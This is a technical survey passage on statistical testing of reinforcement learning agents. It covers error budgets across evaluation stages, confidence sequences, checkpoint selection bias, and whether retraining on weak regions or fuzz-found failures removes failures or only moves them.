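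The 40% is an upper limit as long as every stage uses fresh runs, because the 5% limit then applies to each new test even though each policy depends on earlier results. If tests share data, the safe limit is the sum of the error probabilities, 50%. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* mistakenly gave the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k rounds of improvement as at most twice the error probability of a single test. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected this to k times, which raises the limit for ten rounds at 5% from 10% to 50%.

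The simplest repair is to divide the permitted error among the tests, which costs little:

| Number of tests | Chance of a false pass at 5% each | Error per test for 5% in total | Runs per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 600 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.5% | 1,060 |
| 100 | 99% | 0.05% | 1,521 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.005% | 1,981 |

Ten tests at 0.5% each need about 1.8 times as many runs per cell as a single test at 5%. The last row is plausible, since Müller tested the official start states every 100 episodes for 100,000 episodes.

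If the number of stages isn't known in advance, stage j can get an error probability of 0.05 / (j(j + 1)). That is 2.5% for the first stage, 0.83% for the second, and so on, and the total never exceeds 5% however long training lasts. Another option, which needs fewer runs, is to use the ordinary stages only to steer training and to run a strict test with fresh runs once every region looks good enough. Most stages would then use none of the permitted error.

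The middle column assumes the worst case, in which the policy is just below the threshold at every test and wrongly passes the full 5% of the time. The Okamoto bound is cautious, so a car with a success rate of exactly 0.8 in its worst cell would score above 0.85 after 600 runs in only about one in a thousand tests. Exact and sequential tests don't have this extra margin, so their false-pass rate can be closer to 5%. A very bad policy is also unlikely to pass, because a car that succeeds half the time from some cell has almost no chance of scoring 0.85 there.

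### Looking at the results while they come in

Peeking within a single stage causes the same problem. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of runs is fixed beforehand, and *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes choosing that number after looking at the data as a well-known form of "p-hacking". A confidence sequence avoids this by giving an interval after every run, with a 95% probability that all of the intervals contain the true value. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and still rely on the current interval.

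For runs that end in success or failure, there is a simple way to build one. After n runs with s successes, take each possible success probability q and work out how likely exactly s successes would be if q were true. Discard q if

P(s successes in n runs | q) < κ / (n + 1).

The values that remain form the interval. Dividing by n + 1 widens it so that it stays valid when checked after every run. If the car never fails, the whole interval lies above 0.8 after 29 runs, whereas a test with a fixed number of runs would need 14. If the car succeeds 90% of the time, showing that its success probability is above 0.8 takes roughly 160 runs on average, far fewer than the 600 that the Okamoto bound requires.

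*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) extends the sequential probability ratio test and constructs such sequences for much more general data, with intervals that shrink towards zero width as runs accumulate. Exact sequences need some prior knowledge, such as limits on the possible outcomes. Success rates and Racetrack returns have known limits, but the returns of many simulated robots do not. Asymptotic sequences, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) also reviews, can be used for these returns, but like the Chow-Robbins method, they are only approximately valid for a finite number of runs.

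A confidence sequence applies to a policy that stays the same while the tests run. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe a similar loop for models with unknown probabilities, alternating between sampling and estimating until the estimates are precise enough to prove the property. Their loop can combine the samples from all rounds because the model never changes. An agent changes with every update, so pooling the runs from several evaluation stages would estimate the average of several policies. Each stage must start a new sequence, and the stages must still share the allowed error.

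### The best of ten checkpoints

Choosing between saved policies, or checkpoints, leads to a different error. Suppose ten checkpoints all succeed in exactly 90% of runs, and each is tested on 100 runs. Their scores have a standard deviation of about three points. The highest score averages 94%, and it is 95% or more in 45% of cases. Reporting the highest score therefore overstates that checkpoint's success rate by four or five points. With 738 runs per checkpoint, the excess falls to about 1.7 points.

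Two published estimates are better than the true optimum. MoGym's best policy for a city-driving task scored 86.57%, but exact model checking shows that no policy can exceed 86.45%. In David and colleagues' introductory example, the lowest possible expected cost is exactly 204, but one learned strategy's cost was estimated at 203.7. Both differences are within the sampling error, but choosing policies by test score favours those whose scores are too good by chance.

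A lucky estimate can also mislead the learning. If the UPPAAL loop keeps the recorded cost of its best strategy, and that cost came out low by chance, the loop can reject a later strategy whose true cost is lower. Testing both strategies again side by side would prevent this.

The way to correct the reported score is to freeze the chosen network, test it with fresh runs, and publish only the second result, as Meerkamp did. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* separates search data from test data for the same purpose. Thomas and colleagues nevertheless recommend a variant that reuses old test runs in later rounds, because they expect the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh the small bias. The guarantee no longer strictly holds for this variant, since the old runs influenced which policies came next.

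If the score is the success rate in the worst cell, picking the best of ten checkpoints raises it by only about half a point. But noise makes the lowest of 606 estimates about three points too low, so the lowest few cells still need a fresh test.

### What a pass covers

A pass applies to one network with its weights frozen. It holds only if the car drives as it did in the test, without the random actions it takes during training.

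An estimate applies only to the simulator it was made in. A car that passes on the Maze map, where one acceleration in ten fails, may do much worse on ice, where half of them fail. More runs in the same simulator can't show this. Thomas and colleagues make a similar point about recorded data: their guarantee is only approximate if the future differs from the past, which is why advertisers often retrain their systems every day.

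A pass also applies only to the start states in the test. On Racetrack, the car is at a standstill in these states, so a pass covers only the fast driving that the car reaches from them. In MiniGrid, a pass doesn't even cover every starting position of the obstacles.

### Training on after a pass

An agent that passes can fail after further training, because an update that improves one drive can spoil another. Dasagi and colleagues list errors in the value estimates, badly chosen settings and poor exploration as causes of sudden drops in performance. The agent produces its own training data, so a worse policy collects worse data, and recovery can take a long time. For this reason, Dasagi and colleagues go back to a saved version, whereas training on a fixed dataset is often stopped at the first decline.

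EID may also cause a policy to get worse in a region where it had improved. Once a weak region scores as well as the others, its share of starts returns to normal, which was too little practice to learn the skill in the first place. Any decline would be detected only at the next evaluation stage, up to 10,000 episodes later.

The safe course is to save the network that passed and keep training a copy. If the copy later seems better, it has to pass its own test.

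### When the estimates level off

Many people stop training when results no longer improve. Whether evaluation stages can detect this depends on whether they compare single cells or the average over all cells. For a single cell with a success rate of 0.9, the difference between two estimates of 738 runs each has a typical error of 1.6 points. A cell that improves by half a point per stage therefore looks flat from one stage to the next, even though it gains five points over ten stages. The change in the average over all 606 cells has a typical error of only about 0.06 points, but the average can also stay flat when some cells improve while others get worse.

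(PyDSMC has an option to stop "on convergence", but this ends the test when the confidence interval is narrow enough. It has nothing to do with whether the agent has finished learning.)

Even a true plateau has several possible causes. The agent may be close to the best possible policy, as plain DQN was on Barto-small. It may be stuck with a policy that any small change makes worse, like Müller's PPO agents that drove only in a straight line. Or it may never have found the goal, so its success rate stays at zero.

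The estimates look equally flat in all three cases. Only a comparison with the best attainable value can tell the cases apart, and nobody knows that value for large tasks. Meerkamp could compute it on Maze, where the optimum was ten points above plain DQN's 87%. A curve that levelled off at 87% there would have been a reason to change the training method.

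## Does the worst region become safer, or do the failures move?

Most results so far are averages over the whole map, a set of difficult cells, or the starting line. An average can rise while some cells get worse, so we have to compare each region before and after the extra practice to find out whether it removes failures or only moves them.

### Measuring the worst region

An evaluation stage gives every region J a value E(J), and there are four useful ways to summarise these values:

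- The minimum over all regions measures worst-region safety most directly. It is also the noisiest, because it depends on a single low estimate.
- The mean of the worst 10% of regions is steadier. On the Maze map it would cover 61 cells. It can still hide a small dead end. On the earlier map with 400 free cells, eight of which always end in a crash, the minimum is 0 but the mean of the worst 40 cells is 0.8.
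- The variance across regions measures how unevenly the agent performs.
- The change in each region, E_after(J) − E_before(J), locates the gains and losses.

Here are four regions before and after a stretch of training:

| Region | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 |
| Minimum | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
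| Mean | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Variance | 0.030 | 0.021 | −29% |

The variance fell by 29% and the weak region gained 30 points, but the worst value is unchanged and is now in region 3. With 100 runs from each region, the weak region has 30 fewer failures and there are 50 more elsewhere.

The falling mean is a warning here, but the mean can also rise while the worst region gets worse. Suppose eight regions are at 0.95 and two at 0.55. After more training, nine are at 0.92 and one that used to be at 0.95 is at 0.50. The mean has risen from 0.87 to 0.878 and the variance has fallen by 38%. These changes are close to the best result in *DSMC Evaluation Stages*, which reports a variance up to about 40% lower and a slightly higher average. Only the minimum and the changes per region show that the worst value has dropped from 0.55 to 0.50 and that the failures have moved to a different region.

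Results for a fixed set of cells, such as the dead ends, show whether those cells improved. To find out whether a new weak spot has opened up elsewhere, we also need to measure the worst tenth of cells, picked separately for each policy. If the dead ends improve and the worst tenth does not, the failures have moved.

A fair comparison also needs a control, because any further training improves some cells and worsens others, even without evaluation stages. The group's matched random seeds make a control easy to set up, since the agents with and without evaluation stages are identical until the first stage. Training both further and comparing each with that shared starting point would show how much of the movement EID causes beyond what ordinary training does.

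If even a perfect driver often fails in some regions, such as the shortcut on Narrow Alley, the largest gap between attainable and actual value is a better measure than the lowest actual value.

### Why a trade is avoidable in principle

The Bellman optimality equation, which defines the best possible Q-values, is

q*(s, a) = E[R + γ · max q*(S′, a′)],

where R is the next reward and S′ the next state. The equation doesn't contain the start distribution. The best action in a state is therefore the same wherever the run began, which is why one policy can be optimal from every state at once. Starting more runs in the dead ends changes how quickly the agent learns the parts of this policy, but not the policy itself.

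(The 100-step limit is a small exception. A car with five steps left should take risks that a car with sixty left should avoid, and the state in Racetrack contains no step counter. The state in the group's MiniGrid version does. Since most successful drives end well before the limit, this can hardly matter much.)

The argument assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training finds it. If either assumption fails, the regions may compete. As a crude model, suppose the network is too small to tell two cells X and Y apart and has to choose the same action in both:

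| Action | Success from X | Success from Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Right | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With equal practice in both cells, turning left looks better on average, 0.75 against 0.725, so the network turns left and Y is the weak region. EPR with the usual priority floor of 0.2 then draws 72% of the replayed records from Y. At this mixture turning right looks better, 0.78 against 0.66, and after retraining X is the weak region, at 0.60. The next stage puts 63% of the weight on X, and the network goes back to turning left. The failures therefore move between Y and X at each stage. Under EID the network switches more slowly because the buffer also keeps the old drives, but it doesn't stop switching.

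A car that picks one of the two alternating networks at random before each drive is safer than a car that always uses the same one. It succeeds in 77.5% of runs from X and 70% from Y.

The limit of 10,000 episodes between two stages creates a milder conflict, because every episode that EID adds in a weak region is taken from another region. When the average evaluation value is 0.9, a cell with a perfect value gets two thirds of its usual starts. This is harmful only if the agent forgets what it learned there.

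### What theory says about restarting elsewhere

Training from one start distribution and being judged on another is an old problem. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, analysed it for what they call a restart distribution. Let μ be the distribution of starts in training and D the one that matters in the end. For the trained policy π, let ε be the average gain still available from changing a single action, taken over the states that π visits in training. The shortfall from the best policy is then bounded:

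V*(D) − V^π(D) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² · max d*(s) / μ(s),

where V is the expected return, d*(s) is the share of discounted time that the best policy spends in state s when it starts from D, and the maximum runs over all states.

D can be any distribution, even a single dead-end cell. Training from a broad μ thus gives some protection to every start, but the protection is weakest for states that the best policy needs to visit and μ rarely contains. EID changes the ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often μ contains it. If EID starts four times as many runs in a failing cell, that cell's ratio falls to a quarter of its value, while the ratio for a perfect cell rises by half.

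The result shows what matters but gives no usable number. With γ = 0.99 the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so even a tiny ε yields a bound far above the 100 points for reaching the goal. On Racetrack the ratio is also infinite if all runs start at a standstill, because μ is then zero for every moving state. A sharper version of the bound replaces μ(s) with the time the trained car spends in s, so moving states count as long as the drives pass through them. RARE restarts from archived states, which puts some moving states into μ directly.

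The bound also allows the failures to move, because ε is an average. Even when ε is small, the remaining error can be in any state.

### Rules that aim at the worst region

Some training methods make the worst group their explicit target. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which comes from supervised learning, looks for network weights θ that minimise the largest loss of any group:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ).

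In a common implementation, every group has a weight q_g. After each step, the algorithm multiplies q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. A group whose loss stays high therefore gains weight. If the loss is convex in θ, the average solution over training has a worst-group loss that approaches the lowest attainable value. Neural network losses are not convex, so for them this result motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it will reach that value.

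In the example with X and Y, the weights would settle near 46% for X and 54% for Y, where both actions look equally good. Averaged over training, the network would turn left about 38% of the time, and the success rate would be about 0.735 from either cell. The last network alone would still have one weak cell.

EID has no such guarantee, because its weights depend only on the current scores and can never differ by more than six to one. A short calculation shows what it aims at instead. Assume that the score is the quantity that training maximises and that β is equal for all regions. Training then raises the sum of (1.2 − E(J)) · E(J) with the weights 1.2 − E(J) held fixed. For a small step, this is the same as lowering the sum of (1.2 − E(J))². The average of these squares is

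(1.2 − Ē)² + variance of E across regions,

where Ē is the average of E. In effect, EID pursues a higher average and a lower variance together, which fits the published results. It does not pursue a higher minimum. In the example with ten regions, this target improves from 0.135 to 0.120 although the worst region drops by five points.

Raising the weights to a higher power would bring EID closer to a worst-region rule. With the present weights, a region at 0.55 gets 2.6 times as much practice as one at 0.95. With the fifth power of the weights, it would get about 119 times as much. But such a rule also concentrates practice on regions where failure is unavoidable. A car that is certain to crash has the largest possible loss at every step, so the worst-group method would end up spending nearly all its effort on that case. With its limit of six to one, EID avoids this problem but loses the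 guarantee.

Minimax-regret curricula, which give the agent the levels with the highest regret, avoid the hopeless levels because regret is zero there. But they can get stuck on levels where training can't remove the regret. Suppose two mazes look the same from the start, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. An agent that sees only part of the maze has to guess, so its regret stays high in at least one of them however long it trains. The curriculum then never selects a third maze with lower regret, even if practice could remove that regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this regret stagnation. It proposes keeping the behaviour already learned for the worst levels and then minimising the largest regret among the others.

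The car in Racetrack sees its whole state, so a large enough network could bring every regret to zero. But a network that confuses X and Y has the same problem as the agent in the mazes, and one of the two cells always has a regret of at least 0.3. A pure maximum-regret rule would then ignore a third cell with a regret of 0.2, even though the agent could easily learn it. RARE's priority floor prevents this by giving every archived state some share of the practice.

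### What the grid-world studies reported

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* reports averages over the map and over selected regions, heat maps, and, for the DQN agents on Racetrack, the variance across cells. It does not report the minimum, the mean of the worst tenth, or the change per cell. The heat maps colour every cell, so readers can spot a dead end but not a loss of three points. Gros and colleagues evaluate RARE only from the official start states, where an average over the short starting line can hide one bad cell. Müller adds an average over all map cells.

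"Variance" also means something different in each of these studies. In *DSMC Evaluation Stages* it is the spread between cells, which is the measure relevant to local robustness. In Müller's work it is the spread of returns between runs from the starting line. Scherer reports a reduction in the spread between agents trained with different seeds. A method can lower any one of these without changing the other two.

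The evidence for gains in weak regions is good. In Meerkamp's tests on Maze, the hard cells gained about 27 points and the whole map gained about six, so total failures fell. On average, the other cells stayed the same if hard cells make up 22% of the map, and got worse if hard cells make up more than that.

There is also some evidence of losses elsewhere. EID's gains with dueling DQN on MiniGrid came with a slightly lower average over the whole grid, and Meerkamp found slightly worse driving near the goal on two maps. These losses are small next to the gains on Maze, but a small drop in an average over many cells could come from a one-point loss everywhere or a large loss in a few places.

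The clearest case of failures moving is in the work with restarts, where Müller's early agents practised so much elsewhere that they forgot how to drive from the starting line. The balancing weight ψ protects only the official start states. If the agent loses a skill in another part of the map, ψ is not affected unless drives from the starting line also get worse.

The missing measures would have required no extra simulation. Each stage already estimates E for every region, so an agent with ten stages provides nine before-and-after comparisons per region. If the 2023 Maze map has 606 free cells, that is 5,454 comparisons per agent.

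Rutherford and colleagues studied curricula over levels and measured each agent on its own worst levels, where selecting training levels by learnability gave clearly better results. However, their levels were randomly generated rooms and mazes rather than start states of one map.

### Failures that a stage doesn't see

Even a full table of changes per region would miss some failures, because each stage tests few states. On the Maze map, the 606 start cells tested are 0.4% of the 155,136 possible states.

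In MiniGrid, a region's score can mislead because it comes from a single representative. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), who developed the importance-driven testing described earlier, accept a similar risk in *Test Where Decisions Matter*. To save time on large tasks, they group similar states into clusters and test a fixed share of each. If every tested state is safe, they count the whole cluster as safe, and otherwise they count it as unsafe. They acknowledge that this can miss unsafe behaviour. If 5 states in a cluster of 100 are unsafe, testing 20 states has a 32% chance of missing all five, and testing a single representative has a 95% chance.

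Pranger and colleagues' method treats a whole cluster as unsafe if one of its states is unsafe, whereas an evaluation stage gives a region the score of its representative state. The region can therefore lose priority when its representative improves, even if its other states got worse. EID does at least train on the whole region, because it draws the start state at random from that region.

On Racetrack, every test starts with the car at rest, so the stage doesn't directly test states in which the car is already moving. Retraining can change the route so that the car enters a bend faster than before. If it crashes there, the score of a distant start cell drops, but the stage doesn't locate the cause. If no tested drive reaches the bend at that speed, the stage misses the problem completely, though the agent could still face it when given control of a moving car.

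For tasks small enough to model, Pranger and colleagues' method without clusters could fill this gap. It sorts all states, including the moving ones, into safe and unsafe according to a threshold. When it finds an unsafe decision, it then tests the states that lead there, so the unsafe area grows backwards from the hazard until its border is clear. Running it before and after a stretch of training would produce two complete maps, and any state that is safe in the first and unsafe in the second is a failure that has moved.

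Retraining can also change the kind of failure rather than its location. Goal-reaching probability counts crashes and timeouts alike. If a car starting from some cell reaches the goal in 80% of runs, crashes in 5% and runs out of time in 15%, retraining might raise its success rate to 88% but leave it crashing in the other 12%. The score rises by eight percentage points while the crash rate more than doubles, which may be acceptable for a delivery robot but not for a car. *DSMC Evaluation Stages* and the RARE paper report returns and goal-reaching probabilities without crash rates, although the same test runs would also provide those. Survival probability has the opposite weakness, because a robot that never moves can score perfectly without reaching the goal.

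### Retraining on discovered failures

Researchers outside the Saarbrücken group have also collected an agent's failures and retrained it on them. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed count of what this fixes and what it breaks. Fuzz testing is a software engineering technique that generates many varied inputs to provoke failures.

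The agent in their retraining experiment controls BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot on rough ground. Fifteen numbers describe each test case, including the shape of the terrain, and the agent fails if the robot falls within 300 steps. On 1,000 random test cases it failed 1.6% of the time. Kang and colleagues let random testing and five fuzzers search for crashes for 12 hours each. A crash counted only if a second, independently trained policy managed the same test case, which excludes hopeless ones. (Evaluation stages could use the same trick as a cheap substitute for regret.)

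They then fine-tuned one agent for each search method. Each agent's replay buffer held 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 ordinary ones. Each crash step was ten times as likely to be sampled as an ordinary one, so about 53% of the replayed steps came from crashes. This is EPR with a stronger ratio, ten to one instead of at most six to one.

For each retrained agent, Kang and colleagues give the failure rate on the 1,000 random test cases and the share of regression faults, which are cases that the old agent passed and the new one fails. Together with the 16 original failures, these figures show how many old failures the retraining fixed:

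| Source of the crashes | Failures after retraining | Of these, new | Old failures fixed (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 26 | 20 | 10 |
| MDPFuzz | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| CureFuzz | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| G-Model | 13 | 11 | 14 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | 19 | 15 | 12 |

Retraining fixed most of the old failures every time. With the crashes from random testing, it caused twice as many new failures as it fixed, and in the other five cases about as many. The agent retrained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes had a failure rate of 1.6% both before and after, but 14 of its 16 failures after retraining were new. If each row describes a single agent, none of the net changes is clearly distinguishable from chance. Even in the worst row, with 10 failures fixed and 20 new, a split at least that uneven would come up about one time in ten if fixed and new failures were equally likely.

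Some of this turnover may be unrelated to training on the selected crashes. A walking robot on rough ground is often close to falling, so a tiny change in its gait can affect which terrains make it fall. The experiment has no control agent that received the same number of updates on ordinary data only, so it can't separate the effect of the selected crashes from the effect of further training.

Kang and colleagues also ran each search again on the retrained agents. The results look better when the same method supplies the crashes and does the test. QDFuzz, which looks for crashes that differ from one another, found 2,418 crashes before retraining and 1,414 afterwards, a drop of 41.5%. But against the same retrained agent, MDPFuzz found 31% more crashes than before retraining, and random testing found 15% more. The agent retrained on CureFuzz's crashes did worst under random testing, with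 48% more crashes than before retraining. An evaluation stage that always tests the same representatives has the same weakness as QDFuzz testing its own repairs, because it can show fewer failures while other tests find more.

In 12 of the 30 combinations where one method supplied the crashes for retraining and another did the test, the retrained agent crashed more often than the original. SeqDivFuzz was the tester in five of the 12. It found only 85 crashes in the original agent and about 100 in each of these five retrained agents, so a single first count that was low by chance could explain all five increases. The other seven combinations involve thousands of crashes each.

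SeqDivFuzz supplied the best crashes for an agent to practise on. The agent that used them had 2% to 80% fewer crashes under each of the six methods, although SeqDivFuzz had collected by far the fewest. Kang and colleagues attribute this to SeqDivFuzz stopping test runs early when they resemble previous ones, which leaves a varied set of crashes. Müller's stricter spacing rules for start states follow the same idea.

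The two ways of measuring ordinary performance sometimes disagree. The agent retrained on crashes from random testing failed more often on the 1,000 test cases, but a further 12 hours of random testing found 8% fewer crashes than before. Random testing covers several hundred thousand cases in 12 hours, so its result is probably more reliable, provided the number of cases was similar both times.

A different kind of policy shows the same effect. *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) has a language model revise a policy after studying a recorded run. One type of harmful revision changes one to three parameters in a way that suits the recorded run but disrupts others. Another responds to risks that had not materialised by altering a policy that was already nearly optimal. In the version that revises every time, this happened in 12.6% of episodes on the video game Pong and 14.2% on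 CartPole, a simple balancing task.

### Guarding against new failures

Several methods from 2026 try to prevent the loss of old skills during retraining. *AeroRSI* (2026) trains drones to find a target from verbal directions, and corrects the actions that led a flight astray. A policy that learns only from these corrections changes its behavior in situations that needed none. For example, corrections often involve turns, so the drone starts to turn too much in the rest of the flight. The method therefore also trains the policy to keep its current behavior in states from successful flights, and replays the corrections from the previous round.

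EID has a weaker safeguard. Its priority floor makes sure that strong regions still get practice, but nothing penalises the network for changing its behaviour there. *AeroRSI*'s approach would carry over to Racetrack fairly directly. After each stage, the algorithm could record the network's actions along drives from the cells that passed, and add a term to the training objective that penalises departures from those actions. This would also preserve mediocre behaviour, making it harder to raise a cell from 0.9 to 0.97.

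*Learning from Failures* (2026), a method for tasks whose answers a program can check, adjusts the mixture instead. It regularly measures how well the model still reproduces its earlier successes, then replays more successes if this gets worse and gives failures a larger share if it stays high. It also penalises lost abilities in the reward. Müller's ψ is similar but monitors only the starting line. EID's floor stays at 0.2 whether or not the agent is forgetting, though it could be adjusted using the number of points that previously strong regions have lost, which the stages already measure.

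*F4R* (2026), a method for robots that learn from their failures in use, tests the robot after each round of retraining on both its previous failures and new configurations. Any configurations it fails go into the next round. In MiniGrid, this would mean drawing new representatives at every evaluation stage and keeping the old ones from which the agent failed.
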